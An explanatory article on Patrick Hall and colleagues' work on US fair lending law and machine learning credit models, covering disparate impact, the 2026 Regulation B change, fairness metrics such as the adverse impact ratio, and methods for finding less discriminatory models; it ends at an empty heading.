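# Patrick Hall on US fair lending law and machine learning credit models

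## What does US fair lending law ask of a credit model, and what have Hall and his co-authors written about it?

US fair lending law, a part of civil rights and consumer law, forbids lenders to discriminate against people who apply for credit, whether a loan officer or a statistical model makes the decision. Lenders increasingly build these models with machine learning, in which an algorithm finds patterns in records of past loans that predict repayment. Patrick Hall, a data scientist at George Washington University, has written since 2019 with the economist and statistician Nicholas Schmidt and others about what the law requires of these models. Their main statement is a short review article, *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (Hall, Cox, Dickerson and colleagues, 2021). It takes a conservative approach, advising lenders to keep to the discrimination tests that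 regulators and courts already know and to prefer models whose decisions they can explain.

### From an application to a decision

A credit model usually predicts the chance that an applicant will fail to repay. Schmidt and Stephens (2019), in *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence*, describe how it learns to do so. The builder gives the computer a task (predict default), an algorithm, and a measure of success, such as how few approved applicants later default. If the only input is an existing credit score, the computer might begin by giving everybody the same chance of default. Compared with what past borrowers did, that estimate is too high for people with good scores and too low for people with bad ones, so the algorithm lowers the first group's estimates, raises the second's, and checks again. It stops when it can no longer improve or when it reaches a limit the builder set.

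A working credit model turns many pieces of data about an applicant into an estimate of risk. The lender compares that estimate with a cut-off to approve or refuse the application, and may also use it to set the interest rate.

Lenders have a commercial reason to want better predictions. In a hypothetical example from Schmidt and Stephens, a bank accepts at most a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. It might lend $100 million with a traditional model and $200 million with a more precise one. They also cite Upstart, a lender whose model used data on education and employment. According to figures that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) released, Upstart approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at annual rates 16% lower on average.

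An algorithm will use any data that helps predict default. Schmidt and Stephens discuss research on a German online shop, where customers who typed their names and addresses only in lower case defaulted more than twice as often as others. The difference in default rates between iPhone and Android users was as large as the difference between customers in the middle of the credit score range and those at its 80th percentile. The shop could use such facts without recording anyone's race. But if phone ownership in the United States is correlated with race, a lender that scores applicants by their phones will refuse more members of some racial groups than of others.

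Three federal statutes apply to that lender. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in any aspect of a consumer or business credit transaction. In 1974 it covered only sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of one's rights under consumer credit law. The Federal Reserve Board wrote Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, in the 1970s, and the CFPB took it over in 2011.

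The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other credit tied to a home, such as home equity loans. It bans discrimination based on disability and familial status, among other grounds. The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs how companies collect, keep and use information about consumers' credit. Together with Regulation B, it requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal in an adverse action notice.

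### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Hall and colleagues distinguish two ways a lender can discriminate. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently on a prohibited basis, in the decision itself or in the terms of the loan. It is always illegal, even without proof of prejudice or a conscious intent to discriminate. A model that takes race as an input is the obvious case. *Machine Learning* (2020), a white paper by the companies BLDS, Discover Financial Services and H2O.ai, extends disparate treatment to the use of a "proxy", an input that is a very close substitute for the protected characteristic.

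Disparate impact occurs when a lender applies a neutral policy equally to everybody, but the policy excludes or burdens a protected group more than others. Such a policy may still be lawful if it is justified by a business necessity, such as cost or profitability, and no less discriminatory alternative exists.

The doctrine comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) the Supreme Court rejected an employer's use of intelligence tests and an education requirement, because the company had not shown that they measured how well people would do the job. Later cases worked out who must prove what, and Congress wrote those burdens of proof into the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The resulting test has three steps. The white paper's own example, an applicant's income, fits them well:

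1. The plaintiff shows that a practice falls harder on a protected group. Several minority groups have lower average incomes than non-Hispanic whites, so a lender that weighs income will tend to refuse more of their members.
2. The lender shows a legitimate business need. Here that is easy, since income predicts whether a borrower can repay, and a lender would be careless to ignore it.
3. The plaintiff proposes an alternative that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. This might be some other measure of the ability to repay, used in place of income or alongside it. If such a measure exists, the lender may be breaking the law by relying on income as it does. If none exists, the disparity is lawful.

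In court, opposing parties argue these steps, but Schmidt and Stephens work through all of them on their own, after a lender has built a model and before it uses the model on customers. They usually spend little time on the second step, because banks have strict internal controls on models and someone has already established that the model predicts default by the time the fairness review starts. They still look at each input separately, and any input without a good business reason is removed.

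The main task left is to search for an alternative, and machine learning changes that search. With older statistical methods, a builder had few options beyond adding or dropping variables. With machine learning, as BLDS, Discover and H2O.ai point out, a builder can often produce many models from the same data with almost the same accuracy. That makes a lender's claim that no alternative exists much bolder than it used to be.

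### The writings and the companies behind them

Schmidt and Bryce Stephens published their 2019 article in a law journal for the consumer finance industry. Both worked at BLDS, a statistical and compliance consultancy. Their procedure, which the later papers kept, was to build a baseline model without protected characteristics, test its outcomes by group, and look for a model that predicts about as well with less disparity. Schmidt and Stephens showed little concern about training methods that use protected characteristics to reduce a disparity, which the 2021 review treats as legally doubtful.

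Navdeep Gill, Hall, Kim Montgomery and Schmidt followed in 2020 with *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow*, the experimental paper of the group. It combines interpretable models, post-training explanations and discrimination tests in one workflow, and tries them on mortgage data.

The card lender Discover, the machine learning software company H2O.ai and BLDS published the white paper in July 2020. Its stated purpose was to give lenders, regulators and software makers a common vocabulary, and parts of it read like a case for the technology. The companies expected machine learning to bring credit to people with little or no credit history, for instance by considering rent and utility payments. They also warned that excessive layers of governance and regulation could undermine the fairness they are meant to protect.

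Hall and colleagues revised this text into a review that *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* published in June 2021. They removed the warning about excessive regulation and tightened the definitions. The white paper had described disparate treatment as refusing credit or offering worse terms, which on its face would cover every refusal. The review adds that the lender must do so on a prohibited basis.

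Hall, the primary author, had a university post and also worked for the Washington firm BNH.ai. Of the other five authors, Benjamin Cox worked for H2O.ai, three worked for Discover, and Schmidt worked for both BLDS and SolasAI. The review's main illustration is a search that finds less discriminatory versions of a lending model. The review also discloses a provisional patent on the technology behind this search, and Schmidt is one of the inventors.

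The advice comes from people who know what worries a bank's compliance department, and whose employers lend money, sell modelling software or sell fairness testing. These ties matter little for their account of the statutes, which anyone can check, but matter more for their claim that a search will usually find a fairer model with little downside, because some of them earn money from such searches. Hall has since co-written a book, *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications*.

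### The question in the footnote

Hall and colleagues wrote in a footnote to both the white paper and the review that litigants had repeatedly challenged whether, or how far, ECOA covers disparate impact. They called this question outside the scope of their article.

That was a reasonable choice in 2021. Regulation B had recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test", since 1977. The Federal Reserve Board had relied on congressional committee reports, above all one from 1976 in which a Senate committee told courts and agencies that they could consider the effects of a lender's practices and take *Griggs* as a guide.

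President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible in every field. On 13 November 2025 the CFPB (2025) proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The bureau adopted the proposal unchanged in its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for the effects test. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts the special credit programmes that for-profit lenders may offer to disadvantaged groups.

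The CFPB's case rests mainly on ECOA's wording. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. For an antidiscrimination law to do so, the Court said, its text must refer to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset of the people who act, and that reading must suit the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the employment statutes refer to practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker. ECOA makes it unlawful to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the CFPB finds nothing about effects in those words.

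It compares them to a clause in the age discrimination law that covers only disparate treatment, as a majority of the justices agreed in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005). In its view, committee reports cannot supply what the text lacks. The CFPB is also concerned that lenders who fear liability for unequal outcomes may start to consider race when they design their policies. Opponents replied that the CFPB had offered no example of a lender doing this.

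Critics also dispute the bureau's reading of ECOA's text. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) objected that the bureau had not examined the statute's phrase "on the basis of". The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, discusses the same phrase in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). The Supreme Court used it in *Griggs* to describe what employment law forbids, and Congress wrote ECOA soon afterwards with *Griggs* in mind. The CFPB replied that the Court in *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" without any apparent distinction. That reply is fair, and the phrase alone seems not enough to settle the dispute.

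The critics have a stronger argument based on another part of the Fair Housing Act. Section 805 forbids businesses to "discriminate" in home lending and similar transactions "because of" race and other characteristics. It doesn't mention effects either, yet the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that it also covers disparate impact. The NCRC, a coalition of community reinvestment groups, made this argument in its comment.

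The CFPB answers that the Court gave almost no reasons and merely cited an older case, *Board of Education v. Harris* (1979). In *Harris*, the justices read an effects standard into an unclear phrase partly because a neighbouring phrase, joined to it by the word "otherwise", clearly referred to effects, and ECOA has no such neighbouring phrase.

The disagreement therefore depends on what "discriminate" meant to Congress in the mid-1970s. If the word already included unjustified effects after *Griggs*, ECOA needs no further language to cover them, but the CFPB is right if the word takes on that meaning only from nearby text. The critics have the closer comparison, a lending provision in nearly the same words, though the CFPB gives a plausible reason for treating that provision as special.

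Consumer groups also noted that ECOA requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are not. They added that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. This is weaker evidence, because bills fail for many reasons.

Courts have rarely ruled on disparate impact under ECOA, although the doctrine stood in the regulation for almost fifty years. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. Commenters told the CFPB that the Ninth Circuit had held that it does, while the D.C. and Sixth Circuits had only assumed so. Supporters of the rule added that the only appeals court to decide the question had relied almost entirely on the committee reports.

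### What still binds a lender

A regulation cannot change a statute, and since *Loper Bright* (2024) judges decide for themselves what a statute means. A borrower can still sue under ECOA for disparate impact, but must now persuade the court that the CFPB has misread the law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told its clients in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it remains unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's interpretations.

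Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in the federal court in Washington in May 2026. According to NCLC, the complaint challenges the rule's substance, its cost-benefit analysis, the 32-day comment period and the acting director's authority to issue it. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending.

On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a separate suit in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) announced it for the NCLC in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The NCLC is co-counsel in that case, so its descriptions of the rule come from an opponent. The Washington case was still open then; Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the new suit as widening an ongoing legal battle.

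The change matters less for mortgages because the Fair Housing Act still applies. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but the Supreme Court based its 2015 decision on the statute, which only Congress can amend.

State law is the main remaining source of disparate-impact liability outside ECOA for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. The NCLC counts California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that unequal effects may violate state law.

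Romero (2026) reported in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association had asked a federal court to strike down the rule, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices. The CFPB has a similar concern about incentives.

The 2026 rule does not change the requirements for adverse action notices, and disparate treatment remains illegal under ECOA. Under the CFPB's new commentary, a neutral criterion that works as a proxy for a protected characteristic is still unlawful, but only if somebody "designed or applied" it intending to help or harm people on that basis. BLDS, Discover and H2O.ai had described proxies without this condition, and Hall and colleagues wrote that disparate treatment requires no conscious intent.

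A lender who picks certain ZIP codes to keep out Black applicants is liable on either account. A machine learning model may use the same ZIP codes because they predict default, without anyone intending to exclude those applicants. The new commentary probably doesn't cover that case, and until July 2026 the effects test was the part of Regulation B best suited to identify it.

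## How do they measure disparate impact, and why not with academic fairness metrics?

To find out whether a model burdens a protected group, a lender compares the model's results for that group with its results for a control group. Hall and his co-authors use measures that agencies and courts used long before machine learning. Computer scientists have proposed many others, a large share of which compare a model's error rates across groups. The two approaches can favour different models, so the choice of measure can affect who gets a loan.

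### Three measures of a gap

The adverse impact ratio (AIR) divides one approval rate by another:

AIR = protected group's approval rate ÷ control group's approval rate

If a lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, the AIR is 0.75. The measure comes from employment law. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, trace it to guidelines that four federal agencies issued in 1978 on hiring tests. The agencies wanted a practical way to decide which tests deserved their attention. If the ratio fell below four-fifths, or 0.8, they generally treated that as evidence of adverse impact and expected the employer to show that the test was valid. Above 0.8, they generally left the employer alone.

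The marginal effect (ME) subtracts the same two rates:

ME = control group's approval rate − protected group's approval rate

In the example it is 20 percentage points. Hall and colleagues take this measure from a 2015 report on the CFPB's supervision of lenders.

The standardized mean difference (SMD) compares scores instead of decisions:

SMD = (protected group's average score − control group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

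Statisticians call the standardized mean difference (SMD) Cohen's d, after Jacob Cohen, who described values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as small, medium and large. Dividing by the standard deviation lets an analyst compare gaps in different things, such as closing fees and interest rates. *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow with Focus on Interpretable Models* (Gill et al., 2020) notes that analysts calculate the standard deviation in several ways, including over everybody, over the two groups being compared, or as a weighted combination of the two groups' standard deviations. If a high score means high risk, a positive SMD is bad for the protected group.

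AIR and ME depend on where the lender sets the cut-off, while an SMD based on scores does not. Schmidt and Stephens give a hypothetical model with two possible cut-offs on a credit score. A cut-off of 600 classifies 75% of borrowers correctly and gives an AIR of 0.65. A cut-off of 700 classifies 73% correctly and gives an AIR of 0.79, and they think the higher AIR probably justifies the lower accuracy. This increase is unusual, since a stricter cut-off more often lowers the AIR by excluding proportionally more of the group with lower scores. But the example shows that one set of scores can produce very different ratios.

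A lender could exploit this by choosing a cut-off that equalises approval rates while the scores still favour one group. Raghavan and Kim warn that the ranking may cause harm later, if somebody uses it for another decision. In lending, that decision could be what interest rate to charge.

AIR and ME can also rank gaps differently. In one of Raghavan and Kim's examples, an employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, below the threshold, although the gap is half a percentage point. Another employer hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants. It passes with a ratio of 0.81, although the gap is 17 points and it rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as white applicants.

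### When a gap counts as evidence

Even a perfectly even-handed lender will show some difference between groups by chance. The usual legal standard for ruling out chance goes back to *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection. The Supreme Court said a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. The Court soon applied the idea to employment, and it became the common 5% test, which requires a gap of at least 1.96 standard deviations.

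The four-fifths ratio alone doesn't account for sample size. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with ten. Each hires 30% of men and 20% of women, for a ratio of 0.67. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the four-fifths test for discriminating against men instead. The larger firm's gap is only about 1.6 standard deviations, so it is not statistically significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the same rates would give a gap of more than five standard deviations.

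Large lenders have the opposite problem, because with enough applicants even a trivial gap is statistically significant. Gill and colleagues therefore also look for practical significance, meaning that the gap exceeds a threshold for evidence of illegal discrimination. They note that agencies have seldom written down such thresholds. The main exception is the 0.8 threshold for AIR, which comes from the employment context, and they doubt that it applies to other measures.

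They call 0.8 a rule of thumb, not a law, but they describe a statistically significant ratio below it as prima facie evidence, enough to make the other side justify its practice. Courts have been less consistent. According to Raghavan and Kim, a ratio below 0.8 is sometimes enough and sometimes not, especially with small samples, and a ratio above 0.8 does not clear an employer. The Supreme Court remarked in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank* (1988) that the rule had given courts no more than a rule of thumb. A lender can reasonably use 0.8 to decide which models to examine first, but meeting that threshold does not protect the lender legally.

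### The 2020 mortgage test

Gill and colleagues tried these measures on real loans. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires mortgage lenders to report borrowers' race and sex, whereas other lenders generally may not ask, so mortgages are the obvious choice for a public experiment. The team trained its models on 160,338 loans from a 2018 sample and tested the models on another 39,662.

The models predicted whether a loan was "high-priced", meaning its annual rate was at least 1.5 percentage points above an estimate for similar loans. Their ten inputs included income, property value, the size of the loan relative to the property, and the borrower's debts relative to income. Borrowers with a predicted probability of 0.20 or less counted as receiving the favourable outcome.

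One model was a monotonic gradient boosting machine. It adds up many small decision trees under constraints, for example that a higher debt-to-income ratio can never lower the predicted risk. The other was an explainable neural network, which combines several small networks that a modeller can plot one at a time. In the table, a false positive is a borrower whom the model flagged but whose loan was not high-priced.

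| Groups compared | Model | AIR | ME (points) | SMD | False positives, protected group | False positives, control group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | Boosting machine | 0.776 | 18.3 | 0.628 | 31.5% | 15.0% | 2.10 |
| Black and white | Neural network | 0.743 | 21.4 | 0.621 | 29.5% | 12.0% | 2.45 |
| Women and men | Boosting machine | 0.948 | 4.1 | 0.084 | 20.8% | 18.2% | 1.15 |
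| Women and men | Neural network | 0.955 | 3.6 | 0.105 | 15.8% | 13.1% | 1.21 |

For Black borrowers, both models had AIRs below 0.8, a statistically significant shortfall from parity, and medium SMDs on Cohen's scale. Gill and colleagues write that such results would typically warrant further review. The AIRs for women were also statistically significantly below parity, but at about 0.95 they would probably not cause concern. In a sample with 8,301 women and 13,166 men, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

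The neural network was right about 70.2% of Black borrowers, compared with 65.4% for the boosting machine, and it wrongly flagged fewer of them. But it looks worse for Black borrowers on AIR and ME. The ratio of false positive rates also rose, because the network reduced false positives more for white borrowers.

The published AIR and ME together imply that the boosting machine gave about 63% of Black borrowers the favourable prediction and the network about 62%. Combined with the accuracy and false positive rates, they also imply that about 22% of the Black borrowers and 9% of the white borrowers had high-priced loans, and that the boosting machine caught about 55% of the high-priced loans to Black borrowers while the network caught about 70%. The network flagged slightly more Black borrowers because it was better at finding the high-priced loans.

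Whether that is an improvement depends on why those loans were expensive. Unlike a default, a high price is a lender's decision. If lenders overcharged some Black borrowers in 2018, a more accurate model reproduces that overcharging more closely.

Gill and colleagues saw the same pattern of errors in simulated data, where the network again made fewer mistakes about the protected group while the ratio between the groups got worse. But the outcomes differed, because in the simulation the protected group's rate of favourable outcomes rose from about 29% to 32%. Its AIR still fell from 0.752 to 0.727 because the control group gained more. A lender that looked only at AIR would have picked the model that approved fewer people from the protected group. Gill and colleagues call the choice between such models a policy question.

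The measures split differently for women. The network did slightly better on AIR and ME, and the boosting machine did slightly better on the SMD and the false positive ratio.

The experiment tested race and sex separately, so it gives no result for Black women. The data also contain only loans that lenders made. The AIR of 0.743 is therefore based on predicted prices for people who got a mortgage, and it does not measure how a model would treat rejected applicants.

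### Why not balance the errors?

Hall and colleagues observe that academic work on fairness has concentrated on balancing error rates, while regulators and courts have generally looked at differences in favourable outcomes, regardless of the true outcomes in each group. Some software follows the academic approach, and Hall and colleagues include an H2O.ai product among their examples. They accept that error rates are important and often useful, but warn that a lender who chooses between models on error rates alone may make ME worse. They consider the traditional measures safer, though they gave this advice before disparate impact was removed from Regulation B.

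A hypothetical example shows the conflict. A lender has 1,000 applicants in group A, 900 of whom would repay, and 1,000 in group B, the protected group, 700 of whom would repay. Model 1 approves 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. Model 2 approves the same percentages in group A, but 95% of repayers and 35% of defaulters in group B.

| Model | Group | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Approval rate | AIR | ME (points) |
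|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 810 | 20 | 83% | | |
| 1 | B | 630 | 60 | 69% | 0.83 | 14 |
| 2 | A | 810 | 20 | 83% | | |
| 2 | B | 665 | 105 | 77% | 0.93 | 6 |

Model 1 scores better on error-rate metrics because it makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups, but Model 2 scores better on AIR and ME. A lender that switched from Model 2 to Model 1 to balance its errors would widen the approval gap from 6 points to 14.

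Model 2 is almost as accurate as Model 1, classifying 87.5% of all applicants correctly against 88%, but it lends to 125 people who default instead of 80. Whether it serves the lender's purpose about as well depends on how much a default costs compared with the profit on a good loan.

The three-step legal test helps to explain why Hall and colleagues prefer to measure outcomes. Differences in repayment don't matter in its first step, only later, when the lender has to justify the practice. An error-rate metric builds part of that justification into the measurement. Under Model 1, group B's lower repayment rate counts as a reason for its lower approval rate before the lender has to give one.

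A lender also can't simply satisfy every measure at once. Schmidt and Stephens support this point with a theorem by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and the same Raghavan about three fairness conditions for risk scores. The first, calibration, means for example that among people with a predicted 20% chance of default, 20% do default, in both groups. The other two, known as balance conditions, require that people who repay have the same average score in both groups, and that people who default do too. Schmidt and Stephens illustrate balance with applicants whom the lender accepts or rejects, but the theorem is about whether borrowers actually repay. All three conditions can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups default at the same rate.

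The invented applicants show why. Let x be the average predicted risk of people who repay and y that of people who default, the same in both groups as balance requires. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average prediction equals its true default rate, which is 10% in group A and 30% in group B:

0.9x + 0.1y = 0.1

0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. A credit model would have to give every repayer a predicted risk of zero and every defaulter a predicted risk of 100%, which no real model can do.

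Equal approval rates, which researchers call statistical parity, also conflict with these conditions when default rates differ. Schmidt and Stephens conclude that the choice often depends on the setting, including the applicable law, and that in credit people tend to focus on statistical parity. The theorem establishes only that a lender has to choose, not that it should choose statistical parity.

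### Qualified applicants and accurate predictions

The legal argument is less secure than Hall and colleagues make it sound. In *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) also want to bring fairness research closer to lending law, but they read the law differently. Drawing on a legal manual from the National Consumer Law Center, they write that comparing raw approval rates is usually insufficient, because higher courts generally expect plaintiffs to compare qualified applicants. The closest academic metric is equality of opportunity, which requires a lender to approve the same share of each group's members who would repay.

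In the invented case, Model 1 approves 90% of the repayers in both groups, so a court that compared only qualified applicants might find no disparity, despite the 14-point gap in approval rates. If Kumar and colleagues are right, an error-rate metric is closer than AIR to what some courts want.

They also cite the CFPB, which in 2015 described a "conditional marginal effect", the difference in the chance of refusal that remains after an analyst holds legitimate credit characteristics constant. The test makes sense for loan officers, who may treat two identical files differently, but it is harder to apply to an automated model. A model that doesn't use race gives identical files identical scores, so if the analyst holds all of its inputs constant, the conditional effect must be zero. The test can detect a difference only if the analyst first decides that certain inputs, such as the brand of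 an applicant's phone, are not legitimate and leaves them out of the controls.

Kumar and colleagues recognise that this is a judgement about what the data mean. They suggest that raw gaps are more concerning when a lender uses unconventional data that predict repayment through traits like trustworthiness, which nobody should expect to differ between racial groups. On that view, AIR deserves more weight for a model built on phone data than for one built on past repayments.

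Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025) raise a different objection in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*. They agree with Hall and colleagues that regulators, enforcement actions and private lawsuits have concentrated on approval rates and loan terms, often through AIR and SMD, but they think this is a mistake. Equal access to credit also requires a model to recognise creditworthy people equally well in each group, and credit scores predict default less well for minority applicants. They call such a difference in accuracy differential validity.

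AIR cannot detect that a model predicts poorly for one group. Suppose the lender in the invented case approved 77% of group B by lottery. The AIR would be 0.93, the same as under Model 2. But the lender would refuse 161 people who would have repaid, compared with 35 under Model 2, and lend to 231 people who would default, compared with 105. A lender's own controls should catch anything as crude as a lottery, but they may miss a model that works well on average and poorly for a small group with thin credit files.

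This is a good reason to check both AIR and accuracy for each group. Hall and colleagues warn against using error rates "alone", which still allows this check. Raghavan and Kim, writing mainly about hiring, would keep comparing selection rates and add tests before a model is used. Developers would report how accurate the model is overall and for each group, and whether people with the same score have the same outcomes in each group.

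These extra tests depend on who would have repaid, and a lender never learns that about the applicants it refused. Kumar and colleagues warn that fairness results based only on approved borrowers can mislead. Lenders often make assumptions about how refused applicants would have behaved, and different assumptions may give different fairness results. The recorded outcomes may also be biased, as the 2018 mortgage prices could be. AIR requires neither the missing repayment data nor unbiased past outcomes, because the lender knows whom it approved, and this is probably the best practical argument for starting with it.

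## How can a lender reduce a disparity without using race or sex in the model?

Leaving race and sex out of a model doesn't remove a disparity, because permitted inputs such as income are correlated with them. A lender with a low AIR has to change the training data, the way the model learns, or the decisions it bases on the scores. Computer scientists have developed methods for all three, but most require the lender to know which group each person belongs to. Hall and his co-authors advise lenders to search instead among models built without that information.

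### Three families of debiasing methods

Pre-processing methods change the data before training. The example in *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* is reweighing, which makes some past borrowers count for more than others. Suppose 900 of 1,000 borrowers in group A repaid and 700 of 1,000 in group B, the protected group, did. If repayment had nothing to do with group, each group would have 800 repayers and 200 defaulters. Reweighing produces those totals:

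weight = number expected if group and repayment were unrelated ÷ actual number

A repayer in group B counts as 1.14 borrowers (800 ÷ 700) and a defaulter as 0.67 (200 ÷ 300). In group A, a repayer counts as 0.89 and a defaulter as 2. The algorithm then learns from data in which both groups repay equally often, so it is less likely to penalise traits that are common in group B.

In-processing methods change how a model is trained. In adversarial debiasing, as Schmidt and Stephens describe it, one model predicts default while a second uses those predictions to predict each customer's race, sex or age. Training makes the first model more accurate and the second less accurate. As a result, the first model relies less on inputs that are strongly correlated with group membership, and it doesn't need an applicant's race as an input after training.

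Post-processing methods change the decisions, and reject option classification changes those near the cut-off, where the model is least certain. A lender that normally refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 20% might approve protected-group applicants up to 23% and refuse control-group applicants above 17%. Two applicants with a predicted risk of 18% could then get opposite decisions because of their race.

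That is hard to distinguish from disparate treatment, but Hall and colleagues have a broader objection. ECOA generally prohibits lenders from using protected status in a lending decision, arguably even to make the decision fairer. Hall and colleagues therefore think methods that explicitly consider it, in training or in decisions, are unlikely to be acceptable. They expect methods that leave the data and decisions unchanged to gain wider acceptance, which is also a reason against reweighing.

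Schmidt co-wrote both papers, but they treat the legal risk of adversarial debiasing differently. In 2019 he and Stephens offered it as a way to find a less discriminatory model, with no legal warning. In 2021 he and his co-authors used it as their example of in-processing, and added in a footnote that such techniques sometimes fail to meet fair lending rules. They cite the 2019 article but don't discuss its advice on this point.

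The same doubt applies to regularization, another of the 2019 suggestions, in which the algorithm weighs accuracy against disparity during training. Schmidt and Stephens used their two credit score cut-offs to illustrate it. The algorithm tries both and can give up two points of accuracy to raise the AIR from 0.65 to 0.79. It needs data on the borrowers' groups to calculate the AIR. A lender could instead make the same comparison between two finished models, which is the approach the 2021 review favours.

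### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Even that comparison needs data on race, which most lenders outside the mortgage business don't have. Hall and colleagues say that lenders are not allowed to collect it. According to *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), lenders can ask borrowers for it, though few do, and the law requires those that collect the data to test for discrimination.

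Testers estimate race instead, usually with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where the applicant lives. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood contains three times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population. The odds that the applicant is Black rise from 40:60 to 120:60, which gives an estimated probability of 67%. A tester can then give this applicant a weight of two-thirds when calculating the approval rate for Black applicants.

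The CFPB described the method in a 2014 white paper, and many companies took that as tacit permission to use it for testing. Black, Bogen and colleagues think it also gave lenders a reason not to ask people their race. No similar method exists for most other characteristics, such as disability. Errors in the estimates also affect any AIR calculated from them, so a small improvement from one model to another may not be real.

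### The search they recommend

The procedure combines the 2019 article's outline with tools from the 2021 review:

1. The lender builds a baseline model without protected characteristics and checks that each input has a business reason.
2. A tester with access to actual or estimated group membership measures the disparity in the model's outcomes.
3. The tester uses explanation techniques, such as Shapley values, to estimate how much each input adds to accuracy and how much to the disparity.
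4. The lender trains alternatives. It drops inputs that add much disparity and little accuracy, tries others that predict well with less disparity, and varies the hyperparameters, the settings that control how an algorithm learns.
5. The lender compares the results and picks the least discriminatory model that still meets its business needs.

Machine learning offers the most at the fourth step. A bank can replace one credit score with another, or it can keep the score and change hyperparameters such as the number or depth of the model's decision trees. Schmidt and Stephens report that changing hyperparameters yields a less discriminatory model in many cases, though not all.

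Hall and colleagues illustrate the outcome with a chart of models produced by an evolutionary search. The search trains a batch of models, keeps those that do best on both accuracy and disparity, varies them to make the next batch, and repeats. On the chart, accuracy increases toward the top and disparity decreases toward the right, so a lender looks for models near the top right corner. Several of them match the original model's performance with less disparate impact, and none uses protected characteristics as inputs.

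This chart is the review's main evidence that the search works, but the evidence is weak. Hall and colleagues call the original model realistic but don't identify its data, so outsiders can't repeat the search. The chart was also produced with the technology in Schmidt's provisional patent application.

### Why near-equal models exist

The search depends on many models predicting about equally well. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) explains that such models usually exist because different imperfect models can make the same number of mistakes about different people.

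Equally accurate models can have different AIRs. In a group of five men and five women, with three creditworthy people of each sex, a model that is 80% accurate misjudges two people, who could be any of 45 possible pairs. If it refuses two creditworthy women, it approves three men and one woman, for an AIR of 0.33. If it refuses one creditworthy woman and approves one woman who isn't creditworthy, it approves three men and three women, for an AIR of 1.

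The variation comes from choices that have no single right answer, such as which records to train on, how to fill in missing data and which random numbers start the process. Developers already try many combinations to find the most accurate model. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that comparing disparities at the same time takes little extra work, and that a lender can almost certainly find some improvement, though not always a large one.

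Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, work out how far a lender could in theory reduce a disparity without losing accuracy. Among the 2,000 borrowers in the reweighing example, a perfect lender would approve 900 people in group A and 700 in group B. If it also approved 200 defaulters in group B, it would approve 900 in each group and be wrong about 200 people, or 10%. So for any model that is right at most 90% of the time, there is a set of decisions that is at least as accurate and has no gap between the groups.

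A lender can't use this result directly, because making those decisions requires knowing in advance who will repay. But it weakens the argument that accuracy makes a disparity unavoidable, since few credit models are close to the point where that becomes true.

Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. A lender that knew everything about its population of applicants could feasibly get close to that model, but real lenders only have samples.

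### How much a search gains

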